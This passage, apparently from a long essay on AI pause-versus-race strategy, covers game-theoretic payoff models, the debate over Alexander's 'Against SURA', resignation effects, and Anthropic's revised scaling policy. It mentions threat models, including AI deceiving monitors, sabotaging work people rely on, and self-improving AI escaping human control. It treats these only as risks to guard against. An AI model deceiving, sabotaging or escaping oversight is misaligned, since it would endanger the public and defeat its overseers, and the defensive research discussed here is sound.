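10q > 6q + 4(1 − q)

which means when q is above one half.

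Now suppose researchers find better ways to monitor AIs during a race, which makes racing worth two points more whatever the rival does. Racing is then worth 8 if the rival pauses and 6 if it doesn't, and the condition for pausing becomes

10q > 8q + 6(1 − q)

so q has to be above three quarters. Two developers who each put q at 60% would have paused before the discovery, and would now race. Each ends up with 6 instead of 10, because of research that made racing safer.

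The improvement does this harm only if q is between 50% and 75%. If both developers put q at 20%, they would race anyway, and the discovery raises each one's result from 4 to 6. People who think a pause is very unlikely can therefore defend Shlegeris's kind of research while accepting that it makes racing more attractive. In the sum of risks over Plans A to D, their opponents have to show that the research would make the better plans less likely by enough to outweigh its benefit.

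Some safety research doesn't raise the threshold. If a new alignment method adds two points to every outcome in the table, including those in which the developer pauses, q still has to be above one half. So people who want to improve the likely course without making a pause harder should look for methods that would be just as useful during a pause. Better ways of detecting deception may qualify, but a safeguard that companies need only because they are moving too fast to check their models properly probably doesn't.

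Verification helps in two ways. Plan A's monitoring equipment would give each developer more reason to expect the other to pause. It would also make pausing alone less costly, because a developer that saw its rival racing could quickly resume. (Geoffrey Irving's conditional pause relies on being able to resume in this way.) If that raised the value of pausing alone from 0 to 3, the condition would be

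10q + 3(1 − q) > 6q + 4(1 − q)

and q would have to be above only 20%. Developers who were quite pessimistic about each other could then still pause.

Assurance isn't enough to persuade a developer to pause if it values racing alone at 12, which is more than it values a joint pause. The developer must also face a penalty for racing. A fine that reduced the 12 to 9 would make pausing the better choice when q was above 80%. This is one reason Plan A includes ways to punish cheating.

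The game also has only two players. A developer with five rivals may get the full benefit of pausing only if all five pause. If they decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to pause for an even chance that all five do (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). A government that regulates all the companies in its country makes a joint pause much easier, because each company then needs to trust the regulator instead of every competitor.

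Finally, the numbers in the table measure how much the developers value each outcome. The public would suffer most of the harm from an AI takeover but receive only part of the profits from winning, so a joint race that a company values at 4 could be worth far less to everyone else. Even if both developers coordinated on the outcome they like best, the public could still end up badly off.

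## Whether pressing for the ideal spoils the fallback

A careful developer that pauses while its rivals race may no longer be in the lead when the most dangerous AI arrives. Scott Alexander wrote *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026, largely because of that worry. It started a month of argument among people who mostly agree that a global pause would be best.

SURA is short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander uses it for the view that stopping and sounding the alarm is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. The view has three planks, all addressed to people who are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that misalignment is a serious danger:

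- Companies must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
- Employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on.

In a reply to Vitalik Buterin, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a global pause that lasts for decades, which he calls Plan A. If nobody can get one, his second choice is Plan C, in which the careful companies agree on a pause among themselves just before superintelligence and use their joint lead over the nearest careless company to work on alignment. Buterin and Pace both object to Plan C on moral grounds.

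The plans need different preparation. Plan A benefits from public awareness, educated politicians and technology for verifying a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies that are as far ahead as possible, have good alignment teams, and will stop when the time comes. According to Alexander, people in AI safety expected until about 2023 that they would have to rely on something like Plan C. Then ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, a pause began to look more achievable, and they put more effort into it. He thinks they were right to do so, but that the shift has now gone too far. He says some newcomers don't know that anyone ever took Plan C seriously, and others think it is an accelerationist plot.

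An example with invented numbers shows why he minds. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would go well 80% of the time, while Plan C, the fallback, would go well 50% of the time. The pause then contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points to humanity's chance of a good outcome, and Plan C contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 45. About 85% of the good futures come through Plan C, so anything that damages it is worthwhile only if it makes a pause much more likely. But if Plan C would go well only 5% of the time, it contributes just 4.5 points, and most of the good futures come through the pause.

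So the argument depends heavily on how much alignment research a short pause could produce. In an older forum comment, Alexander asked how much progress 10,000 copies of a future model could make on alignment in a subjective century. He also assumed a slow takeoff, in which AI advances by a generation every few months for about a year before it starts doing so every few days. A lead of a few months would be worth much less in a faster takeoff.

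The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander and adds an argument about timing. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He compares pausing now to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a model that looks harmless in hindsight. Companies can afford costly precautions only while they are ahead, he argues, so they should save their lead for when it matters. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

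A company can't just save a lead for later, though, because the work that puts it ahead may also bring the dangerous period closer. Suppose a company works faster and increases its lead from two months to four, but its rivals copy its methods and everyone reaches superintelligence six months earlier. The company has gained two months for a late pause and lost six months of ordinary preparation. Alexander could reply that the two months are worth more because better AIs would help with the research, but each would have to be worth three ordinary months to make up for the loss.

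### How far the two plans conflict

Mowshowitz replied to Alexander two days later and accepted much of his argument. He agrees that a global pause is the best option but probably won't happen, and that people should therefore care about doing Plan C well. He calls this Alexander's strongest point.

He disagrees about how often the plans compete. Some actions that help one do hurt the other, but he thinks most of the actions in dispute help both, by different amounts. For example, an alarmed public may make it harder for a chief executive to abandon a promise to pause near the end, which helps Plan C. A company whose leaders fear misalignment may lobby for a treaty, which helps Plan A.

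Mowshowitz also distinguishes carrying out the full strategy from taking a small step towards it. He agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful company closed and every worried employee quit. But a campaigner can only cause a few more people to quit or one company to slow down somewhat, and Mowshowitz expects reasonable efforts of this kind to help even Plan C, although he isn't sure.

Small and large numbers of resignations can have opposite effects because the benefit and the harm grow at different rates. Suppose the publicity from n resignations is worth 10√n, since later ones get less attention than the first few, and each resignation means lost safety work worth 1. Twenty-five resignations then bring a net benefit of 50 − 25 = 25, a hundred bring none, and two hundred do net harm of about 59. Alexander could therefore be right about two hundred and Mowshowitz about twenty-five.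 The real curves are unknown, and each added resignation could at first bring more benefit than the one before, if a large group leaving together got far more attention than the same people leaving one by one.

A third disagreement is about who should do what. Alexander thinks people should support Plan A while preparing for Plan C. Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should do both, but doesn't think it follows that each person or group should. One organisation may do more good by campaigning only for a pause, and another by doing only alignment research.

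Alexander says SURA makes sense only for someone who accepts some combination of four claims: that alignment is nearly hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz doesn't think disproving all four would settle the matter, because there could be other reasons to stop. He respects people who think alignment under Plan C is nearly hopeless, but they haven't fully convinced him.

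According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander even thinks SURA reduces the chance of a global pause. That seems possible for countries at least, since a government that has already stopped unconditionally has little left to offer a rival in exchange for the rival stopping too. Lifland reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He recommends an early American pause, partly as a signal to China, that can end if negotiations fail. The threat to resume gives America something to bargain with, which an unconditional stop would not.

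### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander is attacking a strawman, and says Alexander admits this deep into the post. Irving also proposes a conditional pause for companies. A company that paused would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of losing them, and would resume training if others didn't follow, so Plan C would still be possible afterwards.

Irving lets the company choose whether to halt only its frontier training runs or also the small experiments that improve later runs. The company would first define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It would then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and adapt it to their own work.

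The following table uses invented numbers to show how much the company's ability to fall back on Plan C matters if a pause fails. The company can either pause now or keep racing and save its whole lead for Plan C. If it pauses and its rivals join, the chance of a good outcome is 80% in every row.

| | Chance of success without pausing now | Chance of success if rivals don't follow | How likely rivals must be to follow |
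|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent stop by a company six months ahead | 50% | 30% | Over 40% |
| Two-month pause by a company six months ahead | 50% | 46% | Over 12% |
| Two-month pause by a company less than a month ahead | 35% | 30% | Over 10% |

For the two-month pause by a company six months ahead, with m as the chance that rivals follow, pausing is better when

0.8m + 0.46(1 − m) > 0.5

which means when m is above about 12%. For a permanent stop, it has to be above 40%. A company less than a month ahead would lose its whole lead in two months, but a lead that short wasn't worth much to Plan C in the first place, so it needs only a 10% chance that rivals will follow.

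Alexander would rather have companies promise to stop if their rivals do. He reasons that this must be easier to get than a unilateral pause, because a company willing to stop whatever happens should be even more willing to stop when its rivals stop too. Irving thinks this misjudges how companies work, because they tend not to act on ambiguous evidence, and keeping such a promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and how they will respond. For example, a rival may announce a halt but continue its small experiments, and someone then has to decide whether the rival has stopped. A unilateral pause requires only a decision about the company's own work.

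Conditional promises have another problem. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can race forever without breaking their word.

Irving's proposal still involves some ambiguous evidence, because the company must eventually judge whether enough others have followed. A company that can't decide will probably carry on with what it is already doing, which is racing if it has only made a conditional promise and pausing if it has paused unilaterally. Irving's version is therefore more likely to produce a real pause, but also more likely to use up the company's lead by accident. The company could limit this danger by announcing a date on which it will resume unless specified rivals have halted specified kinds of training.

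A fixed end date also answers another of Decker's objections. He argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until then would last forever. This is a problem for an indefinite halt, but a two-month pause ends whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

### Dividing effort between alignment and slowing down

Individuals and donors who will never run an AI company face a similar choice. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated where such people should put their money and effort in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were willing to publish. Their views hadn't converged when they used this method in an earlier debate, but this time each convinced the other on many points and their positions "converged a lot".

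Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026) summarises the two sides' statements. It is satire by an AI model, so the details are less certain than the fact that the two converged. One side argued that activism for a slowdown is undervalued, and pointed out that Ralph Nader made cars safer without working on car technology. The other held that broad arguments can't settle the question because the answer depends on the project, and supplied a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates. In the end, the two recommended work on both alignment and a slowdown, along with better models for deciding between them.

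The summary also reports an argument that some alignment research could do harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If researchers fix the visible failures of today's models, there are fewer warnings to frighten companies and governments. But deliberately leaving the failures alone would be risky, because researchers would have to do all the work at the last minute. People could also die if one of the warnings were a serious accident.

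The statements reportedly set an ideal in which fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff quit loudly and more people do so from capabilities work. If all the worried employees left, the optimists would make the decisions. No data supports the 5% figure, but it fits Mowshowitz's point that a few resignations can help even if a mass departure would hurt. Distinguishing between the two kinds of staff also corrects the second plank of SURA, which treats them alike. Losing a capabilities researcher slows the company a little, whereas losing an alignment researcher removes some of what Plan C relies on.

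### How much lead is there to burn?

Plan C is less useful if the careful companies have hardly any lead. In CA23, Anthropic's lead is less than a month by the time it would pause. With Greenblatt's fivefold multiplier for safety labour, that lead would allow less than five months' worth of safety research. Some work, such as training a new model and watching how it behaves, also takes time however many AIs are helping.

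Amodei describes somewhat larger gaps. In his November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both could be right, because he was describing the race so far, while CA23 is forecasting Anthropic's position at one moment.

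Alexander's plan uses the joint lead of all the companies willing to pause, which may be much longer than Anthropic's own lead. Suppose Anthropic is two weeks ahead of OpenAI, OpenAI is two months ahead of the other American companies, and those are eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If only Anthropic pauses, it has two weeks. If OpenAI joins, they have two and a half months, and if every American company joins, they have up to ten and a half. Persuading a close rival to join can therefore gain far more time than pulling further ahead of it.

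This weakens the case for racing as preparation for Plan C. Alexander lists a long lead and careful companies as separate requirements, but competition between careful companies by itself only changes which of them is in front. It can lengthen their joint lead if it pushes them further ahead of everyone else, or shorten that lead if careless companies copy what they learn or work harder to keep up.

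Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, so he would consider even ten and a half months far too short. On that view, Plan C is a poor fallback even if every American company cooperates, and protecting it is a weak reason not to seek a treaty.

### What a resignation achieves

The best evidence on resignations is the case of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon announced his decision on 9 September. Within days, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, which drew more attention.

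One resignation can therefore raise awareness, as Mowshowitz says, but it is hard to tell how much of the surge Coxon caused. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings failed to spread, but that by September the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and AI's successes in mathematics had made people more receptive. Coxon had also given the story to the Wall Street Journal in advance, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thinks nobody involved knew how far the story would spread.

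The heads of the companies may have been moving towards a slowdown anyway, since Altman's remarks about pacing and the employees' petition both date from July. The employees who signed the petition could put pressure on their companies without giving up their jobs. Other researchers had quit over safety before Coxon and attracted much less notice, and each resignation is less surprising than the last, so someone who leaves next month should expect an effect closer to theirs.

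Nobody has measured how much safety work and influence a company loses when a worried employee leaves. In the same forum comment, Alexander says that AI companies already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings about those teams' budgets. Employees can argue for more money as part of their normal work. But a single junior researcher may have almost no effect on those meetings, and can say things after leaving that would be awkward to say before. Shaya Zarkesh's account of Anthropic's changing attitude to racing became public only because Zarkesh had left.

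How people campaign for resignations may matter as well. Decker thinks that treating any job at an AI company as indecent makes warnings easy to dismiss, because companies conclude that their critics would oppose AI however safe it was. Companies have more reason to listen to people who sometimes approve of what they do.

Public awareness could also have unintended effects. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, has met people who think of the public as a wild god that is dangerous to wake. She doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous, and she considers too little regulation a far bigger risk than too much. She argues that even badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident. Someone counting on Plan C has a reason to disagree, since clumsy rules might slow careful companies but not careless ones.

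### What rivals do when one company slows down

Anthropic's recent delay is the closest thing to a test of a unilateral pause. Amodei writes that the company postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. The delay wasn't a response to any incident. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, much as Irving recommends.

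Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it is longer than the lead CA23 predicts Anthropic will have. Yet in Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more. Research continues in the meantime, so the company can probably make up most of the time. If Lifland is right, Anthropic has kept nearly all of its lead but gained the world very little time. A pause that also stopped the small experiments would use up more of the lead and gain more time.

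It is too early to know whether rivals will follow. OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI's abilities came out on the same day as Amodei's essay, so it was almost certainly not a reaction to it. Anthropic also didn't make the length of its delay depend on what anyone else did. If no rival postpones anything by January, that will show only that rivals didn't copy a small, unconditional delay. Testing Irving's proposal would still require a company to name what it wants from its rivals before it stops.

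In June, Anthropic warned that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). The company asked for a way to slow or pause development if AI started improving itself faster than society could handle.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If so, a company that stopped might slow its rivals somewhat even if none of them decided to pause, because they would feel less pressure and lose a source of ideas to copy. But they might instead speed up to take its customers and its place at the front. Both outcomes are plausible, and the six-week delay is too recent and too small to show which would happen.

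Mowshowitz also points out that a company in second place can still show others how to behave responsibly. A pause would therefore weaken a careful company's influence over industry standards less than it would weaken its ability to carry out Plan C, which the company can do alone only if it is in the lead.

### Extreme demands and moderate ones

People who ask companies to stop immediately sometimes hope that milder proposals will look more reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank and have studied whether it helps the moderates or discredits the whole movement.

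In a 1984 study, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received much more money from outside supporters as radical ones became prominent between 1957 and 1970. He concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates, probably because donors wanted to strengthen the moderate alternative. But this was one movement in a turbulent period, and donors had other reasons to give.

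Experiments can separate the causes better. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when its movement also had a radical group, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. SURA is a radical agenda with peaceful tactics, so these experiments give its supporters little reason to expect that demanding an immediate stop will help people who ask for less.

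Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Awareness and support may have risen together for other reasons, and the tactics were again unusually disruptive. In experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest reduced support for the movements that used it.

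These studies mostly concern public opinion, which matters more for Plan A than for Plan C. Plan C depends on a few executives and their staff, whom none of the studies tested. Haines's donors are the closest comparison, since they had money to give and could choose whom to work with. An AI company might likewise prefer to deal with moderate critics because the radical ones want it to close. That would help Plan C only if moderates still worked at the company, and SURA asks them to resign.

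## Whether a company may treat its own conduct as given

The researchers, campaigners and employees who argue about resignations mostly treat the conduct of AI companies as something to forecast. A company can't treat all of its own conduct that way. Shlegeris is predicting other people's choices when he says that a dangerous race is likely, but a company in the race that says the same is partly predicting its own decision.

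Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 98% chance that one leading company keeps racing. If it does, the chance that a dangerous race continues is 95%, and if it stops, the chance is 80%. The forecaster's overall estimate is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.80 ≈ 95%

An outside researcher can sensibly plan around that 95%. The company's directors can't use it to decide whether to stop, because the 98% is a prediction of that decision. They have to compare the 95% chance of a race if they continue with the 80% chance if they stop. If they conclude from the forecast that the race is 95% likely whatever they do, they have assumed that their decision makes no difference.

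The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to their own options while they are choosing between them. But the results of some of a company's decisions depend on what it will do years later, under more pressure and perhaps under different leaders. In those cases it seems prudent for the company to forecast its own behaviour, though philosophers disagree about how much such a forecast can justify.

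### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the best-known example in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The professor is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing prevents him. If he declines, somebody less qualified will write an adequate review. Jackson and Pargetter ask whether he should accept.

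Jackson and Pargetter say that he should not accept. On their view, called actualism, he should compare what would actually happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined. Possibilists, such as Michael Zimmerman, say that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course he is able to complete.

The main objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily. A reliable professor would have a duty to accept, while Procrastinate escapes that duty because of his own laziness. Jackson and Pargetter reply that he is still open to criticism, because he ought to accept *and* write, and he does wrong by not doing both. They deny only that he therefore ought to accept. Possibilism has a practical problem, because if Procrastinate accepts as it advises but then doesn't write, nobody reviews the book.

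Actualism lets the professor treat his future laziness as a fact when he answers the invitation, because answering "yes" today won't make him write next month. But once he is at his desk with the book in front of him, not writing is a decision, and he can't justify it by predicting that he won't write. He may also be able to make himself more likely to write, for example by asking a colleague today to collect a draft every Friday. If that would work, actualists and possibilists can both tell him to accept the invitation.

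### The kidnapper's argument

G. A. Cohen's example, published in 1992, is about who is speaking. A kidnapper has taken a child, and somebody argues:

- Children should be with their parents.
- This kidnapper won't return the child unless the parents pay.
- So the parents should pay.

A friend could say this to the parents, and they could reasonably accept it. It would be shameful for the kidnapper to say the same thing, even though the facts are the same, because the kidnapper makes the second statement true. Cohen proposed an "interpersonal test" of whether an argument still works as a justification when particular people put it to particular others. An argument fails if it takes as given conduct that the speaker would have to justify but can't.

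Cohen's real target was the claim that governments should keep taxes on high earners low because talented people will otherwise work less. He thought an economist could make this argument more easily than the talented people themselves, who decide how hard they work. He wasn't accusing them of being as bad as kidnappers.

Defenders of John Rawls, whose theory of justice Cohen was criticising, reply that principles of justice apply to a society's main institutions. They say people may pursue their own aims and choose their own work within fair rules, whereas a kidnapper has no right to hold somebody else's child. Cohen answered that people who sincerely accept a principle of justice can't ignore it in their daily choices and rely on the rules alone to achieve it.

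### Anthropic's policy change

In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an escape clause originally allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened the clause to cover any rival about to reach one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

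Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to all leading developers.

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones | Make a strong argument that neither customers nor thieves of the model become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
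| Sabotage important work that people rely on it for | Report the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that states, insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

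Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in the first two rows but does not guarantee that it will. For the third row, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gives further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. For example, the research organisation RAND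 says that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible".

An appendix retains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Both sections were still in Anthropic's July version.

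These conditions leave out the case people worry about most, in which several companies are closely matched and one is careless. A single careless rival releases Anthropic from the second promise. The first will rarely apply if CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. Williams and Freund say the change reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

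Anthropic also accepted new duties. If it decides that the risk from the industry's AI is high, and continues partly because rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must explain in a report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

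### Karnofsky predicts his own company

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy. Speaking only for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says he had pushed for the change for about a year. He reports that Anthropic's leaders think there is a reasonable chance that the company's models will cross the higher thresholds within two years. He sees no way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down just as much.

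Part of his case is about rivals. He doesn't think today's race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would gain if all of them held back. He says some companies not far behind would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. This argument does better on Cohen's test than the kidnapper's does, because Anthropic doesn't decide what those companies do.

Another part is about Anthropic. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This is close to the professor's reason for declining the review. A promise to stop would be good if the company kept it honestly, but making the promise might lead the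 company to judge its models less honestly.

The argument is sensible as a forecast, but the company controls much of what it predicts. Anthropic could have kept its promise, just as the professor could have met his Friday deadline, and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. That would have been difficult, since the tests were ambiguous and few organisations were ready to do the job. The new policy moves slightly in this direction by requiring outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

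Karnofsky also writes that he doesn't believe "any frontier AI company", which includes his employer, Anthropic, will pause or slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Williams and Freund, who work elsewhere, also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't follow. This argument is easy to accept from them, but when Anthropic relies on it, people can fairly ask why the company wouldn't follow its own promise. Anthropic would have an answer if its reason were that pausing would make the world less safe. If its reason were that it would find pausing too costly, it would be treating its own unwillingness as a given, as the professor does when he cites his laziness.

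Karnofsky mostly gives the first answer but allows for a different decision later. He says a unilateral pause could one day be the best way to sound the alarm, and he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible. The six-week postponement in November shows that the company can delay without a rule forcing it to, although Lifland's model suggests the delay was too small to matter much.

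A person's position at Anthropic also affects how far they may treat the company's conduct as given. A junior engineer controls only their own job and can predict the company's decisions almost as an outsider would, but the chief executive and the board can't, because they make those decisions. Karnofsky is somewhere in between, since his forecast helped shape the policy it was about.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

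Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the broken commitments separately from the merits of the new policy, which is useful because a company can break its word to adopt a better plan.

Karnofsky says the policy always allowed for revision, including if rivals didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees called the policy an explicit commitment and said people should hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but Williams and Freund also report that many people understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

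People who relied on that impression in deciding, for instance, to work at Anthropic or defend it have a complaint even if the new policy lowers risk. The escape clause weakens the complaint, but Anthropic didn't wait for a situation that required the clause. Karnofsky defends the timing by arguing that the old policy was already distorting the company's work, and that dropping a promise at the last moment would have sent rivals a worse signal.

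### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, organised a public protest nine months later. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It ends by declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calling on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion and that over 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

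The signatories disagree about a lot. They include Nate Soares, who wants a long halt, and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the conditional pause. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also include Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist known online as Beff Jezos. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a company shouldn't warn of a danger, build it, and use the warning to attract investors. So the breadth of the coalition is weak evidence about whether Anthropic makes a catastrophe more likely.

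The signatories single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, although they say its rivals are racing too. Singling it out is fair as a complaint about honesty, but it could teach companies that admitting the danger brings more criticism than denying it. The accusation that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" doesn't fit the February change very well, since the company announced the change and Karnofsky defended it publicly and at length.

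The best defence is that a company controls its own conduct but not its rivals'. Jared Kaplan told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic, unlike the kidnapper, couldn't end the danger by stopping training.

But the other companies can say the same about Anthropic. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If two kidnappers were guarding the child, each could tell the parents that the other would never let the child go, and both might be right. The parents would still expect each kidnapper to try hard to persuade the other, and wouldn't accept the excuse from one who had never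 asked the other to let the child go.

The defence is therefore only as good as the company's efforts to change its rivals' behaviour. In March, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation were weaker than its own reasoning implied they should be. Anthropic has done more since then. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September and Kaplan offered in December to work with OpenAI on measuring limits, but neither step has led to a binding rule yet.

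### Buterin, Alexander and Pace

Alexander's strategic case for protecting Plan C also drew a moral objection. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin appeals to the rule that you should treat people in ways that would make the world better if everybody acted like that. He traces the rule back to the Golden Rule and Kant, and says he learned it partly from Alexander's older essays. One of those essays praised "asymmetric weapons", which work better for people who are right. Logical argument is asymmetric because it is easier to argue well for something true, whereas violence is symmetric because it works just as well for bad people. Buterin says Plan C is the exact opposite of these ideals. A lead in AI is also a symmetric weapon, since a faster training run helps a careless company as much as a careful one.

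EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin expects a race if several companies adopt Plan C, with each treating the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat even though all of them claim to be protecting the public. Suppose four companies each keep racing because they believe they are the safest. At most one can be right, so the rule "race if you are the safest" leads at least three of them to race by mistake.

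In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander points out that Plan C is only his second choice, after a mutual pause. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause of their own. But he never proposed, he says, that people whose attempts at a bargain fail should press the better side to surrender. He offers four comparisons:

- He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.
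- He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but not one country alone while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter, but stays so that bad people don't dominate it.

Alexander's order of preferences answers part of Buterin's charge. If every company and government sincerely followed the rule "seek a mutual pause first, and race only if that fails", they would all agree to pause and nobody would need to race. The rule fails when they follow it insincerely or give up on a pause too early. Each company decides for itself when bargaining has failed, and one that enjoys being in front may be quick to decide that it has.

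Pace objects that in Alexander's comparisons, the better side isn't building the thing everyone fears, and offers others in which it is. In one, a militia plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a third country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction so that it can threaten to do so before a hostile country does. A deadly social network draws users away from an equally deadly one and promises to become safe once everybody has joined. Somebody's employer switches from AI safety to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upright than those of the company already building one.

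Pace is right about Ukraine, whose army defends the country without threatening to destroy the world. The nuclear comparison supports Alexander better, since a country's own weapons are part of the danger and many people still think it shouldn't disarm alone. But keeping weapons as a deterrent is different from racing to build a more dangerous kind, which is what Plan C requires.

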